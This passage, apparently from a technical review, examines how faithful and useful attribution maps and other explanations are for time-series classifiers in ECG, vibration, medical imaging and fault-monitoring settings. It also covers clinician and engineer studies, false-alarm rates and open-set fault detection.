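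A control could help distinguish between these explanations. The team could alter 30% of the samples at random, once as scattered points and once as blocks, and measure how far each method's result falls below the matching control. Arends and colleagues report no such control. Another solution is to alter regions of the same shape for every method. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026), a study of faults in electricity supply, averages each map over blocks of 64 samples and removes whole blocks in order of their average. This makes the comparison fairer but hides any detail finer than a block.

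### Inputs that the network has never seen

In any test that alters the input, the network's score may fall because the altered signal differs from the intact signals used in training, whether or not the altered part mattered to the original classification.

Poolpol and colleagues show how large this effect can be. They used a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They removed patches of each scan, starting with the highest-scored, and measured the area under the network's confidence curve. A smaller area means confidence fell faster, so the explanation is rated better.

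| Order of removal | Filled with an impossibly dark value | Filled with the scan's own darkest value | Skipped by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Gradient attention rollout traces gradients and attention weights through the layers of a transformer, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients. When removed patches were filled with an impossibly dark value, ten standard deviations below the mean, removing random patches lowered the network's performance about as much as removing the ones that Grad-CAM ranked highest. The test could therefore hardly distinguish an explanation from a random guess. The differences became clear when the network skipped the removed patches. A transformer can skip them because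 it processes an image as separate patches, but a CNN's filters need a number at every position.

Grad-CAM was one of the two best methods in the MRI study and the worst on the ECGs. The two studies used different networks, data and ways of altering the input, so a ranking from one may not hold for the other. The MRI classifier was also only moderately accurate, at 57% on three classes.

### Ways to make altered inputs familiar

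One remedy is the remove-and-retrain test, which deletes the highest-scored inputs from every example in the data set, trains a new network on what is left and measures how much accuracy falls. The new network has seen gaps in training, but it is not the network that the map explained. It can also learn from the gaps. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that the shape of the removed region strongly affects the results because it leaks information about the class.

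A test that deletes the regions a map marks and then trains a new network can make an accurate map seem worthless. Suppose that a map correctly marks each burst in the recordings of an outer-ring bearing fault. Deleting the bursts leaves 90 gaps a second, and the new network can recognise the fault from the gaps, so accuracy stays high. Rong and colleagues fill the gaps in a way that makes them hard to detect, and skip the retraining, which cuts computing time by up to 99%. Arends and colleagues adapted their test from this one. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes another approach, which trains a substitute network on images with half their pixels masked at random, so that the masks are familiar to the network but carry no information about the class.

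Software can also replace a part of the signal with something realistic. Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, present an explanation method that divides a signal into regions, such as the P wave and the QRS complex, and uses a statistical model to generate a plausible substitute for any region it removes. They scored GRAIL and 12 other methods by the rank correlation between the importance given to a region and the change in the network's output when that region is removed. They did this with realistic substitutes and again with a cruder replacement:

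| Data | Replacement | GRAIL | KernelSHAP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial signals | Realistic | 0.87 | −0.23 | −0.29 |
| Artificial signals | Crude | −0.18 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| ECG, single lead | Realistic | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| ECG, single lead | Crude | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Industrial sensor (FordA) | Realistic | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Industrial sensor (FordA) | Crude | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

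On the artificial signals, the best method on one test is among the worst on the other. Menadjiev and colleagues warn that methods do better on a test that removes evidence the same way they do. This applies to GRAIL too, since it builds its explanations with the realistic substitutes. They conclude that the disagreement largely disappears on real ECGs, where GRAIL does about as well as two closely related methods even with the crude replacement. But KernelSHAP still does better than GRAIL on that test. On the industrial sensor the ranking reverses again, though by smaller margins than on the artificial signals and with only 24 recordings.

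Realistic substitutes also depend on the model that generates them. Menadjiev and colleagues found that real values fell inside their model's predicted ranges less often than they should. The model's uncertainty estimates were least accurate on the data where GRAIL's explanations scored best.

### Signals with known signs

Researchers can compare a map directly with the right answer when the signals are artificial. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) generated noise with 150 time steps and added a step up, a pulse, a sine wave or a slope at a random position. The two classes differed only in the strength of this pattern or in its length, which was 30 or 60 time steps. The team trained two kinds of network on each of eight such data sets and explained the networks with plain gradients, integrated gradients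 and occlusion.

They gave every map two scores. The first measured how well the map located the pattern, and the second compared the classifier's loss of confidence after altering the highest-scored steps with its loss after altering the lowest-scored ones. The two scores often conflicted. Maps located the pattern better for the class with the stronger or longer pattern in seven of the eight data sets, but they did better on the alteration test for the other class in six of the eight. The correlation between the scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29 across data sets and classes. Averages over all cases can hide such differences between classes, a problem the same team had raised in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025).

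Sound recordings gave a similar result. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) trained a network to count the kicks in sequences of ten drum hits, where the researchers knew the position of each kick. SHAP did best on an alteration test but worst at locating the kicks.

The alteration test may still be right despite these contradictions, because a network may not need the whole pattern. Baer and colleagues note that a network can recognise a step from its edges alone, so a faithful map would mark two short stretches and get a low score for leaving out the rest. In the drum recordings, most of a kick's energy comes at the start. When Bolaños and colleagues counted only the first quarter of a second of each kick as the right answer, the best method located it almost perfectly. The ranking of the methods stayed the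 same, so even an answer that is too broad may be good enough for comparing methods.

Researchers who design a signal know which parts distinguish the classes, but not which of those parts the network uses. Bolaños and colleagues reduced this uncertainty by adding a shortcut on purpose. They mixed coughs into the "happy" recordings of a collection of emotional speech and trained a network on the result. Its AUROC for "happy" rose from 0.76 to 0.94, so it was almost certainly using the coughs, and a good explanation should mark them. An engineer could test an explanation method the same way, by adding a power-supply hum, before relying on it to find unknown shortcuts.

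Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, define the correct explanation by how the classifier behaves. They turn the silhouette of each artificial bird into a signal, the distance from the bird's centre to each point along its edge. To find how important a wing is, they remove it from the silhouette, redraw the outline, and measure how much the classifier's score drops. Their training data include birds with missing parts, so the classifier has seen such signals before.

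They compared the resulting importance scores with the maps from several methods, using a similarity measure that is 1 for a perfect match. No method came close to 1. RISE, which runs the classifier on many copies of the input with random stretches masked, scored highest at 0.52. LIME scored 0.44 and KernelSHAP only 0.007, perhaps because the software treated each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate feature.

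Their definition also has a weakness. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a bird, removing only one changes nothing, so both get an importance of zero even though the classifier uses them. Shapley values would divide the credit between the two and get a lower score as a result. The classifier was also fairly poor, with an F1 score of 0.63, but this does not change what counts as a faithful explanation of it.

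Researchers sometimes treat medical guidelines as the ground truth for ECG explanations. *Beyond Local Inspection* (2026) combines heat maps from many heartbeats and compares them with the regions that guidelines associate with each diagnosis. This is more systematic than showing a few well-chosen examples, but it measures whether the maps are plausible, not whether they are faithful to the classifier.

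### Vibration: a clipped tone and an unbalanced motor

Mey and Neufeld (2022), in *Explainable AI Algorithms for Vibration Data-Based Fault Detection*, applied the idea to rotating machines. They generated a tone whose frequency rises steadily, like the shaft rate of a machine speeding up. In one class they cut off the peaks of the wave at 0.7 of its height, which adds weaker tones at multiples of its frequency. Both classes also contained the same two steady tones, which therefore could not distinguish them. Two CNNs, one trained on the frequency spectra and the other on spectra rescaled to multiples of the shaft rate, both reached 100% accuracy.

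One study tested Grad-CAM, relevance propagation and its own version of LIME, called Global LIME. Global LIME swaps a band of frequencies in all the signals of one class for the same band from the other class, and measures how much the network's predictions change. The study counted the points where the spectra of the two classes differ most as relevant.

| Method | Share of relevant points marked | Share of irrelevant points marked | What the map looked like |
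|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Lowest | Almost none | Marks the added multiples and ignores the steady tones, but marks empty regions for the normal class |
| Relevance propagation | Higher | High | Marks nearly every visible tone, including the steady ones |
| Global LIME | Higher | Almost none | Marks the right region in broad bands, with one map for the whole class |

For normal signals, Grad-CAM's scores correlated negatively with the relevant points. Its share of irrelevant points was low partly because a point counted as irrelevant only if the normal signal was visibly present there, so marking empty regions did not count against it. Global LIME had an advantage too. Swapping a band that is the same in both classes changes nothing, so LIME could hardly have marked the steady tones.

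Mey and Neufeld assumed that networks with perfect accuracy use all the differences between the classes. But a single added multiple might be enough to reach 100%, and a faithful map would then mark only that one. They also had to train with target values of 0.05 and 0.95 instead of 0 and 1, because Grad-CAM relies on the slopes of the network's output, which vanish when the network is completely certain.

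The next experiment used recordings from a real motor with unbalanced weights of different sizes on its shaft. The CNN classified 99.66% of cases correctly with frequency spectra and 98.49% with multiples of the shaft rate, compared with an earlier best of 98.2%. The training and test recordings came from separate runs of the same test rig, so these figures show little about how accurate the CNN would be on other motors.

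An imbalance shakes a machine once per turn, so an engineer would expect a strong signal at the shaft rate. For the network trained on frequencies, Grad-CAM marked the tones that rise with speed, but its map for the other network was much less clear. Relevance propagation marked mainly the constant resonances of the rig for the first network, but clearly marked the first two multiples of the shaft rate for the second. Most of the multiples that Global LIME marked were below the tenth, but it also marked bands around the 14th, 17th and 24th.

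These differences are hard to judge because the two networks may have learned different signs. All three methods also marked far more of the spectrum than the physics of an imbalance requires. Mey and Neufeld suggest removing the parts that Global LIME scores as zero and checking whether accuracy holds up, but they did not run this test. If the network stayed accurate, that would support the zero scores but would not show that the high scores were right.

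### Six levels of explanation

Arends and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat attribution maps as exploratory tools, justify their choice of method and check it on the specific task. They also propose a scale that ranks explanations by how much they convey. The ECG examples below are theirs, and the bearing examples are invented.

| Level | ECG | Bearing |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No explanation | "Atrial fibrillation: 97%" | "Outer-ring fault: 97%" |
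| 1: Location | Heat map over the P wave in lead V1 | Heat map over the bursts |
| 2: Effect of a change | A shorter PR interval raises the confidence in a normal rhythm | Removing the 90 Hz component lowers the fault score |
| 3: Named feature | ST elevation in lead V2 | A peak at the BPFO |
| 4: Causal reasoning | ST elevation in the lower leads, with opposite changes elsewhere, suggests a heart attack | A peak at the BPFO suggests a crack in the outer ring, because each ball strikes it in turn |
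| 5: Expert explanation | Combines the ECG with the patient's history and the medical literature, and predicts what will happen without treatment | Combines the spectrum with the bearing's age and load, and predicts when it will fail |

All 12 methods in the study are at level 1. According to Arends and colleagues, counterfactual ECGs and prototype networks offer a way to reach levels 2 and 3.

The scale measures how informative an explanation is, and a more informative explanation can be less faithful. For example, a program that attaches the textbook reason to each diagnosis could give the level 4 explanation in the table for a network that relied on a hum. An engineer can test a level 2 explanation by making the change it describes and running the network again. Explanations at levels 4 and 5 also include claims about the heart or the bearing, which can be correct even if the network never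 used them.

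## How engineers and clinicians use explanations

An explanation can accurately describe how a classifier reached its result without helping its reader decide whether to treat a patient or stop a machine. Studies of readers measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse: liking (whether people find the explanation clear or helpful), trust (whether they are willing to rely on the classifier), and decision accuracy (how often they reach the right diagnosis). More trust in the classifier improves decision accuracy only when the classifier is right.

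### Ratings of ECG heat maps

Riek, Gokhale and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical usability of deep learning-based saliency maps for occlusion myocardial infarction identification*, showed three clinicians 100 ECGs from patients with chest pain. A CNN had estimated from each ECG whether the patient was having a heart attack caused by a blocked artery. The clinicians judged each plain ECG before seeing its heat map. On a scale from −3 to +3, they rated the maps 0.66 on average for helpfulness and 0.96 for clinical relevance, but rated their confidence in the CNN's predictions 1.71.

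The clinicians evidently trusted the CNN for reasons other than its heat maps, perhaps because its accuracy was close to their own (an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.855). They noticed that the maps often emphasised leads I and aVL even when other leads showed obvious ST changes. The study measured liking and trust, but not whether the maps changed any diagnosis.

In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, two physicians examined Grad-CAM maps from a network that predicts a person's sex from an ECG. The researchers concluded that the maps gave doctors no meaningful information. This was a hard test because doctors do not normally use ECGs to determine a patient's sex, so they had little to compare the maps with.

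Preferences also vary between studies. The medical professionals consulted for *Explainable AI (XAI) for Arrhythmia detection from electrocardiograms* (2025) preferred heat maps to counterfactuals. In a randomised study that tested explanations of medical images on 118 non-experts, counterfactuals did better than LIME and relevance propagation on understanding, trust and satisfaction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes that study and another in which 27 ophthalmologists looked at six kinds of AI output. How well they thought they understood the output often differed from how well they actually did.

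### From ratings to decisions

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. The table shows how many studies measured each outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Better | Mixed | No effect | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Perceived usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
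| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Resistance to wrong AI answers | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The results for diagnostic decisions look encouraging, but some of the benefit comes from the AI's answer rather than its explanation. In one of the positive studies, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right in 82.5% of cases on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also had a SmoothGrad heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

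About two thirds of the studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed had ten clinicians or fewer, and they rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps during their normal work. The AI was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. In another, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with increasingly detailed explanations. The extra detail made the explanations harder to understand, did not change trust and reduced diagnostic agreement.

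### When the classifier is wrong

People often accept a wrong suggestion from a computer even without an explanation, a tendency called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

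An explanation should help a reader see when a classifier relies on the wrong thing and reject its answer. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised test of this idea, which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. In the test, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants used a patient's history, test results and chest X-ray to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing the patient's breathing failure.

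Each participant saw two cases without AI, three with a standard classifier and three with one that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the participants also saw heat maps. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The table shows the changes from that baseline in percentage points.

| Classifier | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

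The heat maps recovered about 2.3 points of the accuracy lost with the biased classifier (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the data are consistent with a modest benefit or a small harm. Even a 7.2-point benefit would have left the participants about four points less accurate than they were without AI.

According to the University of Michigan, the heat maps visibly marked irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour says clinicians have to understand what a map shows. Someone who sees one map with a highlighted bone has to work out that the classifier is using age as a cue, while a researcher who compares hundreds of maps can look for a pattern. Heat maps may therefore help researchers find a shortcut before a classifier goes into use, but be nearly useless for catching the shortcut's effect on one patient.

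In a similar study by Ud Din and colleagues, clinicians accepted 86% of deliberately wrong classifications. In the two studies that found a benefit, the explanations were designed to discourage quick agreement. One made the AI's advice harder to accept without thought, and the other presented contrasting explanations, as in a court case.

A trial in which all the advice is correct cannot detect over-trust, because an explanation that merely persuaded people to agree would also raise their accuracy. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that its trial has this limitation. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. Suppose a doctor working alone is right in 80 of 100 cases, and the AI's advice corrects 12 mistakes but introduces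 7 new ones. Accuracy rises to 85%, but clinicians can identify the 7 patients who were worse off only if the first decisions were recorded.

### Explanations in sentences

Written reasoning might be easier to check than a coloured patch. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone, and each of the other three received advice from GPT-4, an older language model, in a different format.

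| Format of the advice | Change in radiologists' accuracy | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists who followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (not significant) | 75% | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | +2.5 points (not significant) | 65% for the first choice | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 80% | 30.4% |

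Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists recognise the model's mistakes. The last column only partly supports this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses less often than those who saw the list of five, but as often as those who saw little or no explanation.

Some of the gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was slightly more accurate when it reasoned step by step. The reasoning had no significant effect in cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the advice made the most difference. Step-by-step reasoning still did better in a regression that controlled for whether the advice was correct.

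The radiologists do not seem to have checked the reasoning closely. When GPT-4's diagnosis was correct, they followed it in 90.8% of cases if the reasoning was also correct and in 94.0% if it was not. They also rated all three formats as similarly helpful, so their ratings could not have been used to pick out the format that led to the most correct diagnoses.

### What a maintenance engineer needs

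All of these trials tested medical decisions. A maintenance engineer makes a different kind of decision, which depends on four questions that a bar chart of feature scores mostly leaves unanswered.

| Question | What would answer it | What the bar chart shows |
|---|---|---|
| Which part is damaged? | A peak at the fault frequency of one part | The names of features. The height at the BPFO points to the outer ring, but kurtosis can rise with impacts anywhere in the machine |
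| How bad is it? | The size of the damage, or a trend since the last inspection | How much each feature changed the classifier's score |
| How long will it last? | A forecast under the planned speed and load | Nothing, because it describes one recording |
| What should we do? | The forecast, plus the cost of stopping, the spare parts available and the consequences of a failure | Nothing |

The second row is easy to misread because a long bar looks like a severe fault. In the toy SVM, raising the amplitude at the fault frequency from 3 to 5 shortened the bar for that frequency.

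Kalogeropoulos, Sovatzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime*, propose a maintenance system for ships in which explaining the classifier is only one part. The system forecasts sensor readings, detects anomalies, assesses the risk and recommends an action, using maintenance records, weather and business constraints as well as sensor data.

### A language model that writes the report

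Some researchers now use a language model to turn feature scores into advice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining*, built such a system for computer-controlled milling machines. A neural network uses vibration from the last seven cutting passes to classify the wear of the tool as incipient, normal or severe. The language model never receives the vibration signal. It receives a record with these entries:

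- the predicted wear state and the network's confidence
- the prediction of a second classifier, a random forest
- the five features that most affected the score, found by setting each feature to its training average and measuring the change
- the trend of each of these features over the seven passes
- a flag that asks for a human check if the confidence is below 0.85 or the two classifiers disagree
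- an action code (continue, replace or review now), which fixed rules derive from the wear state and the flag

The language model writes a summary, interprets each of the five features and recommends an action, which must match the code. In one case, the network labelled a tool as incipient with a confidence of only 0.55. Three of the five features counted against the label, and four had risen and then fallen. The report described this conflict and recommended measuring the wear before deciding whether to replace the tool. This partly answers "what should we do?", but the answer comes from the rules, not the language model.

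Chen and colleagues compared the language model's reports with those from two fixed templates. The basic template only inserts the values into set sentences, and the improved one also groups the features by their effect, describes trends and matches its urgency to the action code. Three engineers, each with more than ten years' experience, rated reports on 100 records without knowing which method had produced each report.

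| Rating from 1 to 5 | Basic template | Improved template | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the engineer what to do next | 3.12 | 3.82 | 4.03 |
| Overall quality | 3.06 | 3.67 | 4.10 |
| Clarity | 3.18 | 3.77 | 4.16 |
| Confidence in making a replacement decision | 2.98 | 3.58 | 3.92 |

The improved template accounts for 59% to 77% of the language model's advantage over the basic template, so most of the benefit came from organising the evidence. All four ratings measure liking or trust. The researchers did not ask the engineers whether to keep or replace each tool, although they could have checked the answers against the measured wear in the data set.

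The classifier also did much worse on new tools. Its F1 score was about 98% when the training and test data came from the same three tools, but 55.91% on a tool that was not in the training data. Chen and colleagues argue that this does not affect their evaluation of the reports, because the language model only has to describe the record correctly. That is true of the text, but an engineer with a new tool could receive an accurate description of a wrong prediction.

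Some of the reasons in the record may be shortcuts. The three features ranked highest in the selection were the average vibration readings along each axis. Chen and colleagues explain that these averages mainly reflect the sensor's offset and slow drift, and may indicate how long the tool has been cutting. A report that names average vibration as a reason for the prediction would accurately describe the classifier, but an engineer could easily mistake the average for a physical sign of wear.

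### Reasons that the classifier never used

The language model can also add unsupported reasons. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving it only the predicted wear state and the confidence. Of the 349 reports that their checking program could read, 228 included claims about features or trends that had no basis in the input. When the model received the full record with a short, general instruction, none of the 552 reports passed every check. With detailed instructions that fixed the facts in advance, 550 of 552 passed, and the other two were unreadable.

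The same instructions forbid the language model from suggesting physical causes. This removes an obvious source of invented reasons, but it also excludes much of what an engineer would want to know. For example, a bearing report could include the fact that a high peak at 90 Hz raised the score for an outer-ring fault, but not that balls were striking a crack, even if they were.

Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026), in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework*, give a language model more freedom. Their framework detects faults in power systems, summarises the SHAP and LIME scores, and prompts a language model for a five-point explanation. One point covers possible problems, such as bias. The summary contains the prediction, the important features and measures of the scores' quality, but nothing about data collection, so a warning about biased data would have to come from the language model's general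 knowledge. The quality measures, fidelity and stability, apply to the SHAP and LIME scores before the language model writes anything, so they would not detect an invented reason.

Fluent text probably makes people trust a wrong diagnosis more, but the studies covered by *Augmentation or erosion?* did not test this directly. A trial could test it by giving maintenance engineers reports on recordings from machines that were dismantled to establish their condition, including some recordings that the classifier got wrong. Some engineers would see only the label, some a template and some the language model's text. Another group could receive text based on shuffled feature scores, a control that *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used with doctors choosing insulin doses. If engineers made the same decisions with real and shuffled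 scores, any benefit from the report would not come from the reasons it gives.

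## What safety-critical monitoring requires

In continuous monitoring, software screens a stream of recordings and people look only when it raises an alarm, whereas in the reader studies someone was already looking at each case. The software might check the record of each flight at an airfield, a patient's heartbeat in intensive care, or the vibration of a substation's circuit breaker, the switch that interrupts the current when there is a fault on the grid.

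### False alarms when faults are rare

Suppose a classifier detects 99% of faults (its sensitivity) and passes 99% of healthy recordings (its specificity). On a test set that is half faulty and half healthy, 99% of its alarms are real. In a plant where one recording in 1,000 shows a fault, 100,000 recordings include 100 faulty ones and 99,900 healthy ones. The classifier raises 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are real.

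| Specificity | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 99.99% | 99 | 10 | 91% |

The explanation of a false alarm may look as good as the explanation of a real fault. A healthy recording usually sets off an alarm because something in it resembles a fault, such as a peak near 90 Hz from a neighbouring machine. A faithful explanation will highlight that peak, which helps an engineer who knows about the neighbouring machine. But an engineer cannot tell from the explanation or a score of 0.99 that 10 out of 11 such alarms are false.

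Waiting for a second alarm would help if the errors were independent, because about 98 true alarms and 10 false ones would repeat, so 91% of the repeated alarms would be real. In practice the gain is smaller, because a healthy bearing with an unusual vibration will probably set off the alarm again.

The same arithmetic applies to the LiteInception aircraft classifier. Wei and colleagues used 11,446 flight records from Cessna 172 light aircraft. About half were recorded before a repair and counted as faulty, and the rest were recorded after it and counted as normal. On these data, 80.49% of the alarms were correct, and the published figures imply that the classifier flagged about 19% of the normal flights. Wei and colleagues estimate that more than 95% of flights in operation are normal. If 5% were faulty, fewer than one alarm in five would be correct.

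Medical screening has the same problem. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* warns that a network can distinguish patients with an uncommon heart disease from others very well and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. The review therefore recommends using such networks to choose patients for a confirmatory scan.

*Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* (Jia, Zhu and Lv, 2026) reports that up to 80% of bedside alarms in neonatal intensive care are false. Networks that also assess signal quality have cut false alarms for a slow heartbeat by about 36%, with a sensitivity of 0.992. If 80 of every 100 alarms were false, this reduction would leave about 51 false alarms and 20 true ones, so about seven in ten of the remaining alarms would still be false. Researchers have tested these networks only on stored recordings, and no prospective study has shown that fewer false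 alarms improve the infants' health.

### Faults that raise no alarm

The classifier with 99% sensitivity misses one of the 100 faults, and that fault is among the 98,902 recordings that raised no alarm. Software could explain every "healthy" label, but nobody would read that many explanations. To find missed faults, a plant has to inspect some machines that raised no alarm or monitor them with an independent method.

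LiteInception uses one network to decide whether a flight was faulty and another to assign each flagged flight to one of 19 fault types. The first network misses 16.76% of the faulty flights, so those flights get no diagnosis or explanation of a fault. A lower alarm threshold would catch more of them but raise more false alarms. In an extreme case of this trade-off, a transformer that Wei and colleagues tested for comparison caught 98.34% of the faulty flights but flagged nearly every flight.

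The team explained only flights that the network had diagnosed correctly, 30 for each fault type. Even on these, the four attribution methods often disagreed. For two of the 19 fault types, their lists of the five most important sensors had no sensor in common. For poor cylinder compression, occlusion marked the first 9% of the flight, while the three gradient-based methods marked stretches that began at 22% or later. Battery current scored highly for all 19 types, so it does little to help a mechanic choose which part to inspect.

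### Faults the classifier has never seen

A classifier trained on healthy bearings, inner-ring faults and outer-ring faults has to give a bearing with a broken cage one of these three labels. Its class probabilities always add up to 1, so it can be confident about a wrong label. If it chooses "inner-ring fault", a heat map will show which parts of the signal led to that label, and an engineer may take the heat map as proof of a cracked inner ring. The toy SVM that labels an extreme fault "healthy" has a related problem, because it also has to label recordings unlike any in its training data.

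*Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) describes what such a classifier should do instead: identify the known faults correctly and reject the unknown ones. *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026) does this with two limits on the distance between a recording and the known classes. It labels a recording "unknown" if either condition holds:

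- The distance to the nearest class is more than 0.3 times the distance to the second-nearest.
- The distance to the nearest class is more than three times the standard deviation of that class.

Suppose the classes have a standard deviation of 0.5. A bearing with cracks in both rings might lie at a distance of 4 from the inner-ring class and 5 from the outer-ring class. The ratio is 0.8, above the limit of 0.3, so the classifier rejects it. Another new fault might lie at 4 from one class and 20 from the next. Its ratio of 0.2 passes, but it fails the distance test because 4 is more than 1.5, or three standard deviations. The researchers chose the ratio limit by trying different values, but a plant could not tune it on faults that it has never recorded.

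A simpler way to detect doubtful cases is to measure how widely the classifier spreads its probability over the K classes:

H = −Σ p_k log p_k / log K

Normalised entropy is 0 if one class gets all the probability and 1 if all classes are equally probable. With four classes, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.12, and 0.50, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.05 give 0.84. If the entropy is above a chosen limit, a classifier with an abstention rule gives no diagnosis and passes the recording to a person.

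Leyva-Vazquez, Rumbaut Rangel and colleagues (2026), in *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection*, tested such measures on bearing data from Jiangnan University in China. They trained three classifiers (a random forest, boosted trees and logistic regression) at 600 and 800 rpm, averaged their probabilities, and tested them at 1,000 rpm. Accuracy was 40.64%, lower than the 50.03% they would have scored by always answering "healthy". When they held out one of the other speeds instead, accuracy was below 28%.

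The error rate was 30.4 percentage points higher in the half of the recordings with higher entropy. Among low-entropy recordings, the error rate was 63.7% when the three classifiers disagreed and 28.2% when they agreed. A plant that made no diagnosis when entropy was high or the classifiers disagreed would still get more than a quarter of its remaining diagnoses wrong.

Logistic regression alone reached 57.91%, and its top probability, the simplest measure, was a better guide to which diagnoses to keep than any measure based on all three classifiers. In another test, the team trained one classifier on features of the signal over time and another on features of its frequencies, and used disagreement between them as a warning. They ranked the diagnoses from most to least certain and averaged the error rate over every possible cut-off. The average was 0.287 with the disagreement measure and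 0.365 with the classifier's entropy, so the warning helped, but many wrong diagnoses would still have gone unflagged.

Training several networks and comparing their answers, a method called a deep ensemble, also works fairly well for detecting unfamiliar data. *Evaluating deep learning models for fault diagnosis of a rotating machinery* (2024) found that it did better on the Case Western bearings than two methods that build randomness into a single network.

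### Sorting faults without labels

When software rejects a recording as unfamiliar, someone still has to find out what is wrong, and an explanation can help. *Explainable AI Guided Unsupervised Fault Diagnostics for High-Voltage Circuit Breakers* (Hsu, Frusque and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for equipment that seldom operates and has few labelled faults. Grid operators often replace circuit breakers after several decades, although many may still work well.

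The team attached three vibration sensors to the spring drive of one breaker and placed a microphone a metre away. They recorded the breaker opening in a healthy state, with the spring 10% too tight or too loose, and with thinner oil in the damper that slows the mechanism.

1. Turn the first half second of each sensor's signal into an image of its frequencies over time.
2. Train an autoencoder on healthy operations only. This network compresses the four images into 80 numbers and rebuilds the images from them.
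3. Flag an operation if the average error in the rebuilt images is more than three standard deviations above the healthy mean.
4. Sort the operations into five groups according to their 80 numbers, without using any labels.
5. Train a small classifier to predict the group, and explain its predictions with integrated gradients. The reference input is the average healthy image.
6. Condense each map into a grid of four frequency bands and five 100-millisecond intervals for an expert to read.

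The system flagged 275 of the 280 faulty operations (98.21%). The groups matched the real conditions for 326 of the 340 operations. Thirteen of the 14 mismatches were between a loose spring and a loose spring plus thin oil.

For thin oil alone, the grid highlighted high frequencies between 100 and 300 milliseconds, where the recording contains an extra vibration. An expert who knows the mechanism could link this vibration to the damper. For the two loose-spring conditions, the grids looked alike, so an expert would probably recognise the spring fault but overlook the oil. Blanking out the highest-scored parts of the images changed the classifier's output more than blanking out random parts, so the maps reflect the classifier at least partly.

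Hsu and colleagues did not ask experts to name the faults from the grids, and they staged all the faults on a single breaker. They trained the autoencoder and set the threshold on the same 60 healthy operations, so the study does not show how often the system would flag a new healthy operation. The healthy recordings from two days formed separate clusters, perhaps because the temperature or gas pressure had changed. An alarm threshold set from a few days of recordings might therefore be too strict.

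If the errors follow a normal distribution, about one healthy operation in 740 will have an error above the threshold. That is harmless for a breaker that opens a few times a year, but a bearing recorded once a minute would set off about two false alarms a day.

### Time to compute and time to read

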